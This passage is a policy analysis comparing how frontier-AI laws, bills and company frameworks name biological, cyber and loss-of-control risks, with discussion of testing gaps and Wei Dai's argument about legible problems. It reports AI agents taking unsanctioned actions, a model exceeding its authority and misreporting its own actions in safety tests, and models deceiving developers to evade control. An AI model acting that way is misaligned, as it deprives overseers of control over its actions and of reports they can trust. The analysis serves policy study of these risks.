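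The order was more specific in its assignments to agencies. The Department of Energy had to build tools for evaluating, "at a minimum", nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy-security threats. Section 4.3 covered infrastructure and cybersecurity. Section 4.4 covered CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons and to recommend how to oversee the models. It gave the Department of Defense 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

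Section 4.4 also contained the order's closest thing to a required safeguard against a pandemic. The White House science office had to write a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA. Agencies that fund biology research would then require the researchers they funded to buy only from suppliers that followed it. This safeguard placed no requirements on AI models, and it would have obstructed even an attacker who did not use AI.

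Evasion of human control had no section of its own and no study, deadline or lead agency. Removing every mention of biological weapons would eliminate most of section 4.4 but leave the reporting system almost intact. No agency would lose a task if the clause on human control were removed.

### The Romney framework and its bill

In April 2024 senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a licensing system for frontier models, but it never became law. The text, archived online as AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or meant for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Its threshold gave biology less special treatment than Biden's order, which covered some specialised biology models below 10^26 operations.

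The proposal's duties were much narrower than its trigger. Developers would have had to build in safeguards against four risks (biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear) and get a licence before releasing a model. The licensing evaluation "would only consider" whether those safeguards were good enough. If a model had repeatedly deceived its developers during testing but refused every request about weapons and hacking, the proposal would not have let the licensing body reject it for the deception.

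The senators had a coherent reason for this. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed, Romney said the aim was to stop foreign adversaries and "bad actors" from misusing advanced AI without hampering American innovation. A closed list also limits a licensing body's power. Developers know the grounds for refusing a licence in advance, and officials can't delay a model because they dislike its political slant.

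The senators invited comments, and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied within weeks. MIRI's *Romney Framework comments* (2024) welcomed the proposal as one of the first in Congress to address extreme risks directly. The main change it asked for was a requirement to evaluate "risks from model autonomy". MIRI pointed out that a system could cause a catastrophe even if its user meant well, and could do so during training or internal testing, before anyone had applied for a licence to release it. MIRI therefore wanted evaluations during development too.

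MIRI also conceded that evaluations for dangerous autonomy would be harder to design than evaluations for misuse, because testers would have to find out everything a model can do. To test for misuse, they can ask experts which actions are the most dangerous and check whether the model helps with them. MIRI thought this difficulty called for more research, but a senator's staff could as easily have taken it as a reason to leave the subject out, since they would have had trouble saying what a developer must do to pass.

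The bill that followed in December 2024, S. 5616, made the limits firmer. Under AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a new office in the Commerce Department would have reviewed models before release and could have blocked them. The bill barred the head of the office from requiring tests for risks other than CBRN and cyber risks. The same limit applied to the red-teaming standards and the grounds for blocking a model. Any changes the Secretary of Commerce suggested to the scope trigger also had to be based on models' capacity to pose those risks.

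S. 5616 also put uplift into legal language. The office would have set a "baseline risk", meaning how well a person could create one of the listed threats without a covered model, and evaluations would have tested for an increase over that baseline. This is a sensible way to measure misuse, but it has no equivalent for loss of control, where there may be no person trying to create a threat and so no baseline to compare the model with.

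MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation presented the bill as a safeguard against the "misuse and misalignment" of powerful models. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The description has some basis, because a misaligned model that was good at hacking might have failed the cyber test. But the office could not have required a test for misalignment itself. The bill addressed the general concern only by requiring the office to give Congress a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every two years. The bill lapsed without becoming law.

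### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 was the first American law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

Biology first appears in the legislature's findings, which open the act and explain why lawmakers passed it. The findings, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". Findings impose no duties, so the example is only an illustration there. The act's trigger is 10^26 operations, including any further training after the original run, and does not depend on the example. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have heavier duties.

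The definition of "catastrophic risk" does most of the work. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
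- evaded the control of its developer or user

The two versions of the pathogen scenario fall under different clauses in this list. The clause on CBRN weapons covers a person who makes a weapon with a model's help. An AI system releasing a pathogen on its own would fall under the clause on unsupervised crimes, as murder, and probably also under the clause on evading control.

The list is closed, so some large-scale misuse falls outside it. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to attack a hospital network and 60 patients die. The harm is large enough, but nobody makes a CBRN weapon, gang members direct every step, and the model never escapes anyone's control. On the plain wording, this isn't a catastrophic risk. It would be if the gang had used the same model to make a chemical weapon. Without the CBRN clause, the law would cover misuse only where a person started a model and then left it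 unsupervised.

The clause on evading control has no such limit because it doesn't specify how the harm must happen. It would cover a model that escaped its developer and caused a disaster by a route nobody had imagined, as well as one that used a virus. California therefore keeps the general capability concern for cases where AI systems escape control but loses most of it for cases where people misuse them, and the Romney framework dropped it for both.

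Lawmakers had considered broader wording. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, ended its list with a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. SB 53 has none. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53 merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the one for "catastrophic risk". That moved the emphasis from what a model can do to particular ways it might cause harm.

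SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they set capability thresholds, assess models against them and reduce the risks, but it does not specify which tests to run. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Before releasing a model, the developer must publish a summary of its assessments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus that the law should require companies to write and publish safety frameworks.

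California requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which gives company thresholds a legal force they used to lack. Anthropic itself wrote CB-1, its threshold for help to novices, but it could now face a civil penalty if it quietly stopped testing its models against that threshold. It may still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A pathogen scenario in a company's framework can therefore create a legal duty that lasts as long as the company keeps the scenario there.

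The incident reporting rules cover loss of control more broadly than biological weapons. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This counts even if nobody is hurt. But the definition covers weapons only once they have done harm, so it would not include a case where a developer discovered that a user had nearly finished a biological weapon with its model's help before police stopped them.

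California will also review its trigger more regularly than its list. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. No official has to check whether the list in the definition of catastrophic risk is out of date, though the legislature could amend it at any time.

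New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now a near copy of California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the earlier version covered harm from CBRN weapons or from a model's autonomous conduct. The amended version adopts California's definition, which lists evasion of control separately.

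The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is stricter than California's law in places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, where California allows 15 days. A large developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system, and from 2028 its annual reports must include any updates it recommends to the law as a whole. That gives New York a regular occasion, which California lacks, to reconsider the list of risks.

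New York's findings repeat California's sentence about catastrophic risks almost word for word, but leave out hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Since the definitions are the same, the omission makes no difference to any developer.

### The European code

The European Union uses both a binding law and a voluntary code. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act's very broad definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely through the products built on a model. It has no list of causes like California's. Peppin and colleagues note that biological risk is one of the dangers the Act associates with such models.

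Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looked at the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and found that only the EU had a binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models.

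The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. A company that doesn't sign it must satisfy the Act by other means. The Code names four systemic risks, which Chin lists as CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must always assess these four and also look for systemic risks that the Code doesn't name, so the list is a minimum. Even without CBRN on the list, a company whose model could help build a biological weapon would still have to find and address that risk.

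Naming a risk can also lead a company to consider a wider range of risks. The four risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* match the Code's list, which probably explains why OpenAI brought back harmful manipulation after dropping persuasion.

### What Washington was considering in December 2026

Since January 2025 the federal government has had no equivalent of Biden's reporting rules. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also has a category of "covered frontier model", but it makes the example part of the trigger. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities, so a model that was very capable in virology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Developers of covered models may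 choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three more ambitious proposals, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

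The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*), and its number is H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). That version required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised it. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive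 of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that federal practice has moved far from June's voluntary scheme.

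The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

A regulator can block a model only for the reasons the law permits. S. 5616 also had an office in the Commerce Department, evaluations and a power to block, but its closed list of dangers would have made all three useless against any danger not on it. The MONITOR Act's licensing power could likewise be broad or narrow, depending on the grounds for refusal in the final text.

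Two parts of the SAFE AI draft, liability for unintended actions and a limit on the growth of capabilities, depend less on any list. Liability doesn't require anyone to have predicted the kind of harm, and the limit would address the general concern directly. Liability can make a developer more careful, but it pays out only after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to sue.

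### Anthropic's four risks

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a proposal, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, mainly for the US federal government. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The framework defines catastrophic risk broadly, in line with California's law, but ties its main duties to four "Enumerated Risks": biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are no longer included. Developers would test their models for each of the four risks, publish the results and issue a full risk report at least every six months. They would also have to start engaging an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage.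 The evaluator would see the unredacted reports and publish a review.

Anthropic's wording covers automated research in "key domains" that could speed up or worsen the other three risks, so it is still tied to the listed risks. Karnofsky used automated research more broadly in his thresholds, roughly as a stand-in for dangers that nobody has listed, since a model that can do research could discover new ones.

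Anthropic offers lawmakers several ways to let an agency block a dangerous model. In one, the agency could act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe in one of four listed categories, or if the developer had not done its reports and evaluations properly. An optional safeguard against overreach would bar the agency from acting on its own judgement of the risk. If lawmakers adopted both options, the agency would have to wait for someone to extend the list before it could act on a fifth kind of danger. Anthropic expects the list to need changes over time, but the annual review it recommends concerns which developers the law covers.

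The second half of the framework, on making society more resilient, concentrates on biological and cyber attacks. Anthropic wants governments to invest in measures such as disease surveillance, stockpiles and sturdier infrastructure, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. The framework offers no comparable programme for loss of control, although disease surveillance could help there too.

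In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

### The texts side by side

| Text | Scope trigger | Named risks | Test duty | Legal force | Are unlisted risks covered? |
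|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | CBRN, cyber, evasion of human control | Report red-teaming results | Binding until January 2025 | Yes in the definition, hardly at all in the agencies' tasks |
| Romney framework (2024) | 10^26, if general-purpose or meant for a listed field | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | Evaluation for a licence | Proposal only | No, apart from studies |
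| S. 5616 (2024) | 10^26, if general-purpose or designed for a listed field | CBRN, cyber | Evaluation before release | Lapsed bill | No, apart from studies |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26; more duties above $500 million revenue | CBRN help, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evasion of control | Developer chooses its tests and publishes a summary | In force since January 2026 | Only if the model evades control |
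| New York RAISE Act (amended 2026) | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | In force from January 2027 | Same as California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Presumed above 10^25 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Evaluate for systemic risks | Act binding, Code voluntary | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Classified test of cyber ability | Cyber | Voluntary | Executive order, with no licensing power | No |
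| FRONTIER Act (revised 2026) | Advanced AI | Depends on final text | Federal evaluations | Pending bill | Depends on grounds for blocking |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Advanced AI | Depends on final text | Evaluation before approval | Pending bill | Depends on grounds for refusal |
| SAFE AI Act (2026) | Advanced AI | Depends on final text | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft | Partly, through liability and limits on growth |
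| Anthropic's framework (2026) | 10^25, plus large AI revenue or research spending | Biological weapons, cyber, loss of control, automated research | Developer and outside evaluator assess each risk | Company proposal | Not until someone extends the list |

The Romney framework and S. 5616 focus most narrowly on weapons, and Order 14409 focuses just as narrowly on hacking. The European rules preserve the general concern most fully. Biden's order included it in a definition but made almost nobody responsible for acting on it. The California, New York and Anthropic texts fall in between, because they name loss of control without specifying how it must cause harm but cover only certain kinds of misuse.

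Every one of these lists includes cyberattacks alongside biological weapons, and loss of control, or something close to it, appears in every text that has bound a frontier developer. The two proposals that most firmly excluded loss of control never became law. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which the pathogen scenario pushed the general danger out of legislation.

The state laws could still be narrow in practice because they let developers decide how to test for each danger. Anthropic, for example, makes firmer promises about biological weapons than about sabotage by its models. A company can do this, follow its own framework exactly, and still comply with California's law.

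## The argument that concrete targets narrow policy

A company that makes firmer promises about biological weapons than about sabotage, and breaks no law by doing so, is just what a critic of biological targets would expect to find. The critic thinks that a vivid example, once it becomes a regulatory target, uses up effort that people should have spent on the danger it stood for. In steps, the argument runs:

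1. Governments and developers have limited attention and a limited capacity to test models.
2. Rules send most of both to risks that someone has named and can measure, such as help with biological weapons.
3. Those measurements do not capture the general capability concern.
4. Policy therefore neglects the general capability concern.

The argument that concrete targets narrow policy also assumes that the effort spent on preventing biological weapons would otherwise have gone to the general danger. Similarly, testing spelling may lead a school to neglect poetry, but only if the school already taught poetry or was about to start.

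"Neglect" is vague too. It could mean that no rule mentions the danger, that rules mention it but nobody tests for it, or that nothing happens when a model does badly on the tests. The remedies differ. A legislature can add a danger to a list fairly quickly, but researchers may need years to invent a missing test, and poor results will have consequences only if someone has the power to act on them.

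### Limited people and limited time

Some testing capacity is scarce. Few people can judge whether a plan for a biological attack would work, and the 153-person laboratory trial took so long that newer models were released before its results were. But a virologist who stops grading attack plans can't simply start checking whether a model hides its intentions, so dropping the biological tests would free up little of the expertise needed to test for loss of control. The two kinds of test compete for more general resources, such as computing time, the weeks between the end of training and a release, and the attention of executives and officials who read the results.

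Capacity can also grow, and fear of a specific disaster may persuade a government to pay for it. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and counted 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it. Thirty assigned this work to a national authority, and 23 set up institutes, testing programmes or similar infrastructure without requiring anyone to use it. Canada has committed to expanding its safety institute, and the European Commission to funding an EU evaluation capacity by 2027.

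Testing for one danger may reveal another. The UK AI Security Institute runs uplift tests, among others. In July 2026 it disclosed nineteen occasions, across ten evaluation runs, on which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The institute was testing what the agents could do, but it also learned something about whether they stayed under control. Institutes don't have to choose between studying capabilities and studying control, because budgets haven't been fixed and the tests overlap.

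### Whether rules name the general danger

The critic's best American evidence is a change at the federal government's AI testing centre. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Carvao, 2025). It stayed within NIST. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

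The mandate does not mention loss of control. Under its closest provision, the centre is to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of foreign adversaries. This would not obviously cover an American model that deceived its own developers.

"Such as" leaves the list open, but "demonstrable" restricts what can go on it. Anyone with the right software can show officials a list of toxic molecules, whereas the general capability concern is largely about systems that nobody has built yet. Nobody can demonstrate a system that people cannot stop until it is too late for the demonstration to help.

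The pathogen scenario may not have caused this narrowing. Lutnick gave another reason, complaining that "censorship and regulations" had passed as national security for too long and promising that they would no longer limit innovators. Carvao read the announcement as a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and found its language somewhat contradictory. The administration disliked broad AI rules and was cutting back, and biosecurity was one of the few subjects it kept. If nobody had connected AI with pathogens, the centre would more likely have had a shorter list of subjects than a broader one.

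In practice the mandate has also turned out to be less restrictive than its wording suggests. The centre has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its mandate in almost the same words as before, with "SI" in place of "AI". Yet in October 2026 the centre helped write guidance on a kind of loss of control. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose systems misbehave during training or evaluation. (CISA is the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure.) It defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant actions without instruction and thereby compromise the limits that keep them to their task or under human oversight.

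NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 400 people discussed topics including harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The focus most likely widened because agents kept doing things they had not been told to do, which made control failures possible to demonstrate. Work on misuse continued at the same time, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for evaluating uplift.

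Outside the United States, the biological example hardly dominates. Schwab and colleagues sorted provisions on systemic risk assessment by the kind of risk they covered, and a single provision could count under several headings. Cross-cutting risks, which aren't confined to one field, had 29 provisions. Fundamental rights and cyber had 21 each, democracy or the manipulation of society had 15, and CBRN and loss of control had 11 each. If the pathogen scenario had displaced loss of control, CBRN should have many more provisions than loss of control, but the two have the same number.

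Outside the EU, the duties in the survey mostly concern people's rights and broad harm to society, in language that drafters took from data protection law. The 29 cross-cutting provisions therefore don't show that policymakers have taken up the general capability concern. A rule can require a company to consider every risk of its hiring software and still have nothing to do with a model that could outwit the people supervising it.

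The counts are also biased in different directions. The researchers included any general AI rule that mentioned CBRN uplift or loss of control and did not do the same for other risks, so both totals of 11 are, if anything, too high. But they excluded defence and national security instruments, which probably contain some weapons rules. They recorded one provision per section of a document, so a long advisory text can count for more than a short binding one. They also left out the United States and China, where developers train most of the leading models, so the survey can't show how the example affected policy in Washington.

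Under the first meaning of neglect, the critic is mostly wrong about loss of control. It appears in the European code and in the state laws that bind frontier developers, though not in CAISI's mandate. The critic has a better case about misuse by routes nobody has listed.

### Whether anyone tests for it

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked how well public benchmarks cover the risks in the EU's Code of Practice. A benchmark is a standard set of questions on which developers report their models' scores. The researchers read the public documents of five large developers and chose six benchmarks, with 194,955 questions in total. They left out benchmarks that test only coding or mathematics. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled every question with the capabilities or tendencies it tested. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those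 of human experts.

The researchers then decided which capabilities and tendencies belonged to each of the Code's four named risks and added up the questions.

| Risk named in the Code | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN |
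| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight |

No question tested whether a model could copy or improve itself, or do AI research on its own. Even the total of 844 overstates how much was tested. The labelling model had classed 813 of those questions as tests of misalignment, but most of them asked about ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model can describe Kant's ethics correctly without tending to follow them. The remaining 31 questions covered power-seeking (15), a model's grasp of its own limits (11) and autonomy (5).

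The CBRN category has 3,396 questions, four times as many as loss of control, but only 17 are about the weapons. Nearly all the rest concern lawlessness or a general tendency towards harmful use. The benchmarks mostly test for hallucination (stating falsehoods as facts), social bias and unreliability. More than half of all the questions were counted as tests of hallucination, often only because a wrong answer to an exam question would be a false statement. The study therefore supports the complaint that public tests miss the general danger, but not the idea that tests about pathogens crowded it out.

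The study's figures depend a good deal on the choice of benchmarks. The researchers list SecureBio's tests among those that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but did not include them in the six benchmarks they analysed. They also acknowledged that METR and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, carry out specialised and often confidential tests. Including SecureBio's tests would have raised the figure for CBRN, and including those from METR and Apollo would presumably have raised the one for loss of control. The study is best read as a measure of how much an outsider could have learned about either danger from general public scores in August 2025, which was almost nothing.

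Research cited by Prandi and colleagues gives one reason to doubt the premise that measurements of named risks miss the general concern. In that research, scores on safety benchmarks mostly followed a model's general ability. If scores on biology tests do the same, regulators could take a sharp rise as a sign that a model had become more capable at many things at once. They would learn little from it about what the model does when nobody is asking it for help, which is also part of the general concern.

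The survey of twenty jurisdictions adds mixed evidence on whether concrete targets narrow policy. Schwab and colleagues found sixteen kinds of test or check in the provisions they read. Human uplift tests appeared in only two provisions, one in the EU Code and one in the UK AI Security Institute's account of how it evaluates models. Controllability tests, which check whether people can stop or override a system and whether it resists being shut down, appeared in four.

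Loss of control is ahead by that count. But three of the four provisions come from one document, the AI Assessment Framework of New South Wales, and the fourth comes from India's AI governance guidelines. If we count documents instead, the two kinds of test are tied at two each.

The British and European uplift tests also differ in scope from the New South Wales framework. The tests are meant for frontier models, while the framework is mandatory for that state's government agencies when they assess AI systems for their own use. It includes specific questions about whether a system shows deception, collusion or self-preservation, but an agency can only decline to use a system that fails and cannot control how an American company trains one.

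The EU Code is the critic's best evidence. It gives CBRN and loss of control equal standing on its list, but the survey found a human uplift test in it and no controllability test. The more easily measured danger got a test designed for it, though signatories can still use red-teaming or capability tests to look for loss of control.

Most of the provisions in the survey, whatever the danger, name a kind of test and don't specify what counts as failing.

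### Whether anything follows from a bad result

Someone also has to act when a model does badly in an evaluation. Schwab and colleagues found that only six of the 136 evaluation provisions were in binding law. Ninety let the organisation assess itself and thirty allowed an independent assessor, with some allowing either. Eleven jurisdictions had a public body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's AI Office could enforce anything based on its findings. The British institute tests models that companies choose to submit and can't make the companies change them. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment required the assessor to give the results to a named authority.

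All of this applies as much to a test for deception as to a biological test, so the pathogen scenario didn't cause this serious weakness.

Secrecy has been a further problem for American officials. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd published a letter asking the White House to let CAISI keep publishing its research (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He was responding to reports that the centre had been told to stop releasing its findings on frontier models, a week after President Trump's order on classified cyber tests. The centre has since published an assessment of at least one Chinese model. Officials can act on a secret result, but rivals, customers and journalists can't use it to pressure the company.

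Companies sometimes act without pressure from a regulator. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had expected to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The model was supposed to carry out more complex tasks with less human help. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authority and the other whether it reported its own actions properly.

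Neither evaluation concerned weapons. A leading developer gave up a planned launch because of how the model behaved, even though its competitors were releasing new models every few weeks. That decision is evidence against the view that only CBRN tests have consequences.

Customers don't want an agent that oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix both faults. Its decision to delay is therefore weak evidence about how a company would treat a dangerous tendency that customers never notice. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Comparison with the previous model is also an odd standard if it is the main one. If two models each exceed their authority in one task out of a thousand, the second is no worse by that comparison, even if it is far more capable and so can do far more damage.

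The two evaluations also show that loss of control can have concrete targets of its own, since a tester can define and count the times a model oversteps an instruction or misreports an action. OpenAI did roughly what developers had done for biological weapons when they used tests involving a novice and a question set as substitutes for the catastrophe itself. A model might pass both OpenAI evaluations and still be dangerous in a way that neither tests for.

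The evidence best fits a modest version of "named but untested". Tests for loss of control exist, but developers design most of them, run them privately and decide what a bad result means, and the rules define these tests less precisely than tests for uplift. The lack of consequences is widespread, but it affects every kind of test.

### Wei Dai's stronger argument

The most serious objection so far to work on biological weapons has been that it takes up time. In November 2025 Wei Dai argued that solving a safety problem that leaders readily understand can do harm. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow anyone else to, while they can see that such a problem is unsolved, but they may well go ahead despite an obscure problem that they don't notice or understand. Solving the obvious problem therefore brings deployment closer and leaves less time for the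 obscure one. Dai concluded that, for someone trying to prevent extinction, work on easily understood problems has low or even negative value, as does research that makes AI more capable, and that making an obscure problem easy to understand is almost as good as solving it.

The idea came to Dai after learning that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai felt bad about the news, which was puzzling because Dai had repeatedly asked for more philosophers in the field. Dai realized that the actual wish was for more people to work on the problems that leaders overlook.

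Dai's essay wasn't about pathogens, but one reader reported caring slightly less about protection against AI-related CBRN threats after reading it. A hypothetical example shows when that would be the right response. Suppose a company won't release a model until its biological safeguards work. They will take 18 months to build, or 12 with extra effort, and an obscure problem will take 24 months to solve. The extra effort brings the release forward by six months, which leaves six fewer months to work on the obscure problem before release. But if safeguards against hacking must also be ready and will take 20 months regardless, the release happens at 20 months either way, and the extra effort on biology takes no time away from the obscure problem. And if competition will force the company to release at 12 months whether or not the safeguards are ready, the extra effort protects people from month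 12 to month 18, again without reducing the time for the obscure problem.

The answer therefore depends heavily on whether leaders really wait. Let *q* be the probability that they do. Suppose that releasing the model without biological safeguards would add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and that losing six months would add 1 point because of the obscure problem. On average, the extra effort then removes 2(1 − *q*) points of risk and adds *q* points, so it does more good than harm if *q* is below two-thirds. If losing six months would add 10 points instead, *q* would have to be below one-sixth. Someone who believes, as Dai does, that the obscure problems could be fatal can therefore reach Dai's conclusion even if they think leaders usually don't wait.

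Many replies disputed the assumption that developers would wait. One reader pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" episode involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Others said that developers already release models with known alignment problems and would continue even if someone showed them a 20% chance of disaster. The record on biology is mixed. Anthropic had its biology classifiers ready before it released Claude Fable 5, which fits the pattern Dai describes, but the developers with no published biological evaluations seem unlikely to have been waiting for results.

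Another reply was that "good things are good". The reader distrusted any argument of the form "don't do this useful thing, because other people will react badly to it", but didn't rule out that this one was correct. The answer was that the same reasoning would excuse people who make AI more capable, since their work also does harm only if somebody else deploys the result too early or fails to secure it.

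Dai anticipated an objection from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who has defended work on today's models as preparation for harder problems: researchers sometimes have to solve an obvious problem first to learn how to solve an obscure one. Amodei similarly described nearer risks to the Senate as practice for remote ones. How far this helps depends on what people learn from the practice. Securing a model's weights or running an independent test teaches skills that apply to other dangers, while tuning a filter to recognise questions about virology mostly teaches skills specific to that filter. Dai responded to the objection by asking whether some problems are even less legible than the one Christiano was preparing for.

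One reader who largely agreed with Dai had a different worry, that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. The main example was training models on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach a model to give answers that people like, whether or not they should like them. A comparable danger exists in biology if training a model to refuse alarming questions makes it look better behaved than it is. A separate program that blocks the same questions shouldn't have this effect, because it leaves the model unchanged.

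Several readers asked for examples of illegible problems, and Dai later published a list. Some of the listed problems had become more legible over the years, which is good by Dai's own standard but makes them worse examples of illegible problems.

Applied to regulation, Dai's argument favors strict biological thresholds, a conclusion that a critic of biological targets may not welcome. In Dai's account, solving the legible problem causes harm because it lets the release go ahead. A rule that forbids release until someone has solved that problem delays the release for as long as the threshold is hard to satisfy, which allows more time for every other problem, including those that nobody has noticed. Dai should instead fear a threshold that is easy to satisfy, for example with a filter that a company can build in a few weeks and that leaves its leaders believing they have dealt with safety.

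People can change that belief directly. One participant in the discussion suggested that the most important illegible problem might be that decision-makers don't realize they shouldn't consider only the problems they understand. An executive who realized this would not treat a good result on biology as permission to release a model, and Dai's mechanism would lose most of its effect.

### Policy without the pathogen scenario

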